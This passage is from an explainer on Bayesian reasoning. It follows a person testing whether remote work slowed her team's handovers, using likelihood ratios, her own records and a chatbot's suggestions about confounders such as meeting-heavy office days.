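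| Reads the best study cited on each side | The study that found lower output fits her team slightly better | 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25 | 61% |
| Asks "A team's handovers slowed after it went remote and changed its software. Which records would show why?" | The chatbot suggests comparing days when both people were in the office with days when they were not | 1 | 61% |
| Makes that comparison | Handovers were just as slow on office days | 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 | 44% |

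The two persuasive pages, which would once have raised her confidence to 75%, now leave it unchanged. The largest change comes from her own records, and the chatbot helped most by suggesting which ones to check. If those records had shown faster handovers on office days, the ratio would have been 0.70 ÷ 0.40, or 1.75, and her confidence would have risen to 73% instead.

She then considers the opposite by asking herself whether she would have trusted the comparison if it had supported her. She asks the chatbot, "What could make a comparison between office days and remote days misleading?" It suggests, among other things, that people may come in on days full of meetings, which would slow handovers for a different reason. She checks the calendar and finds that office days did have twice as many meetings, so the comparison is weaker evidence than she thought. If she now gives it a ratio of 0.8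 instead of 0.5, her confidence returns to 56%.

All this might take an afternoon, while the original page took half a minute. That would be too much for a lunchtime conversation, but not for a decision to order the whole team back to the office.
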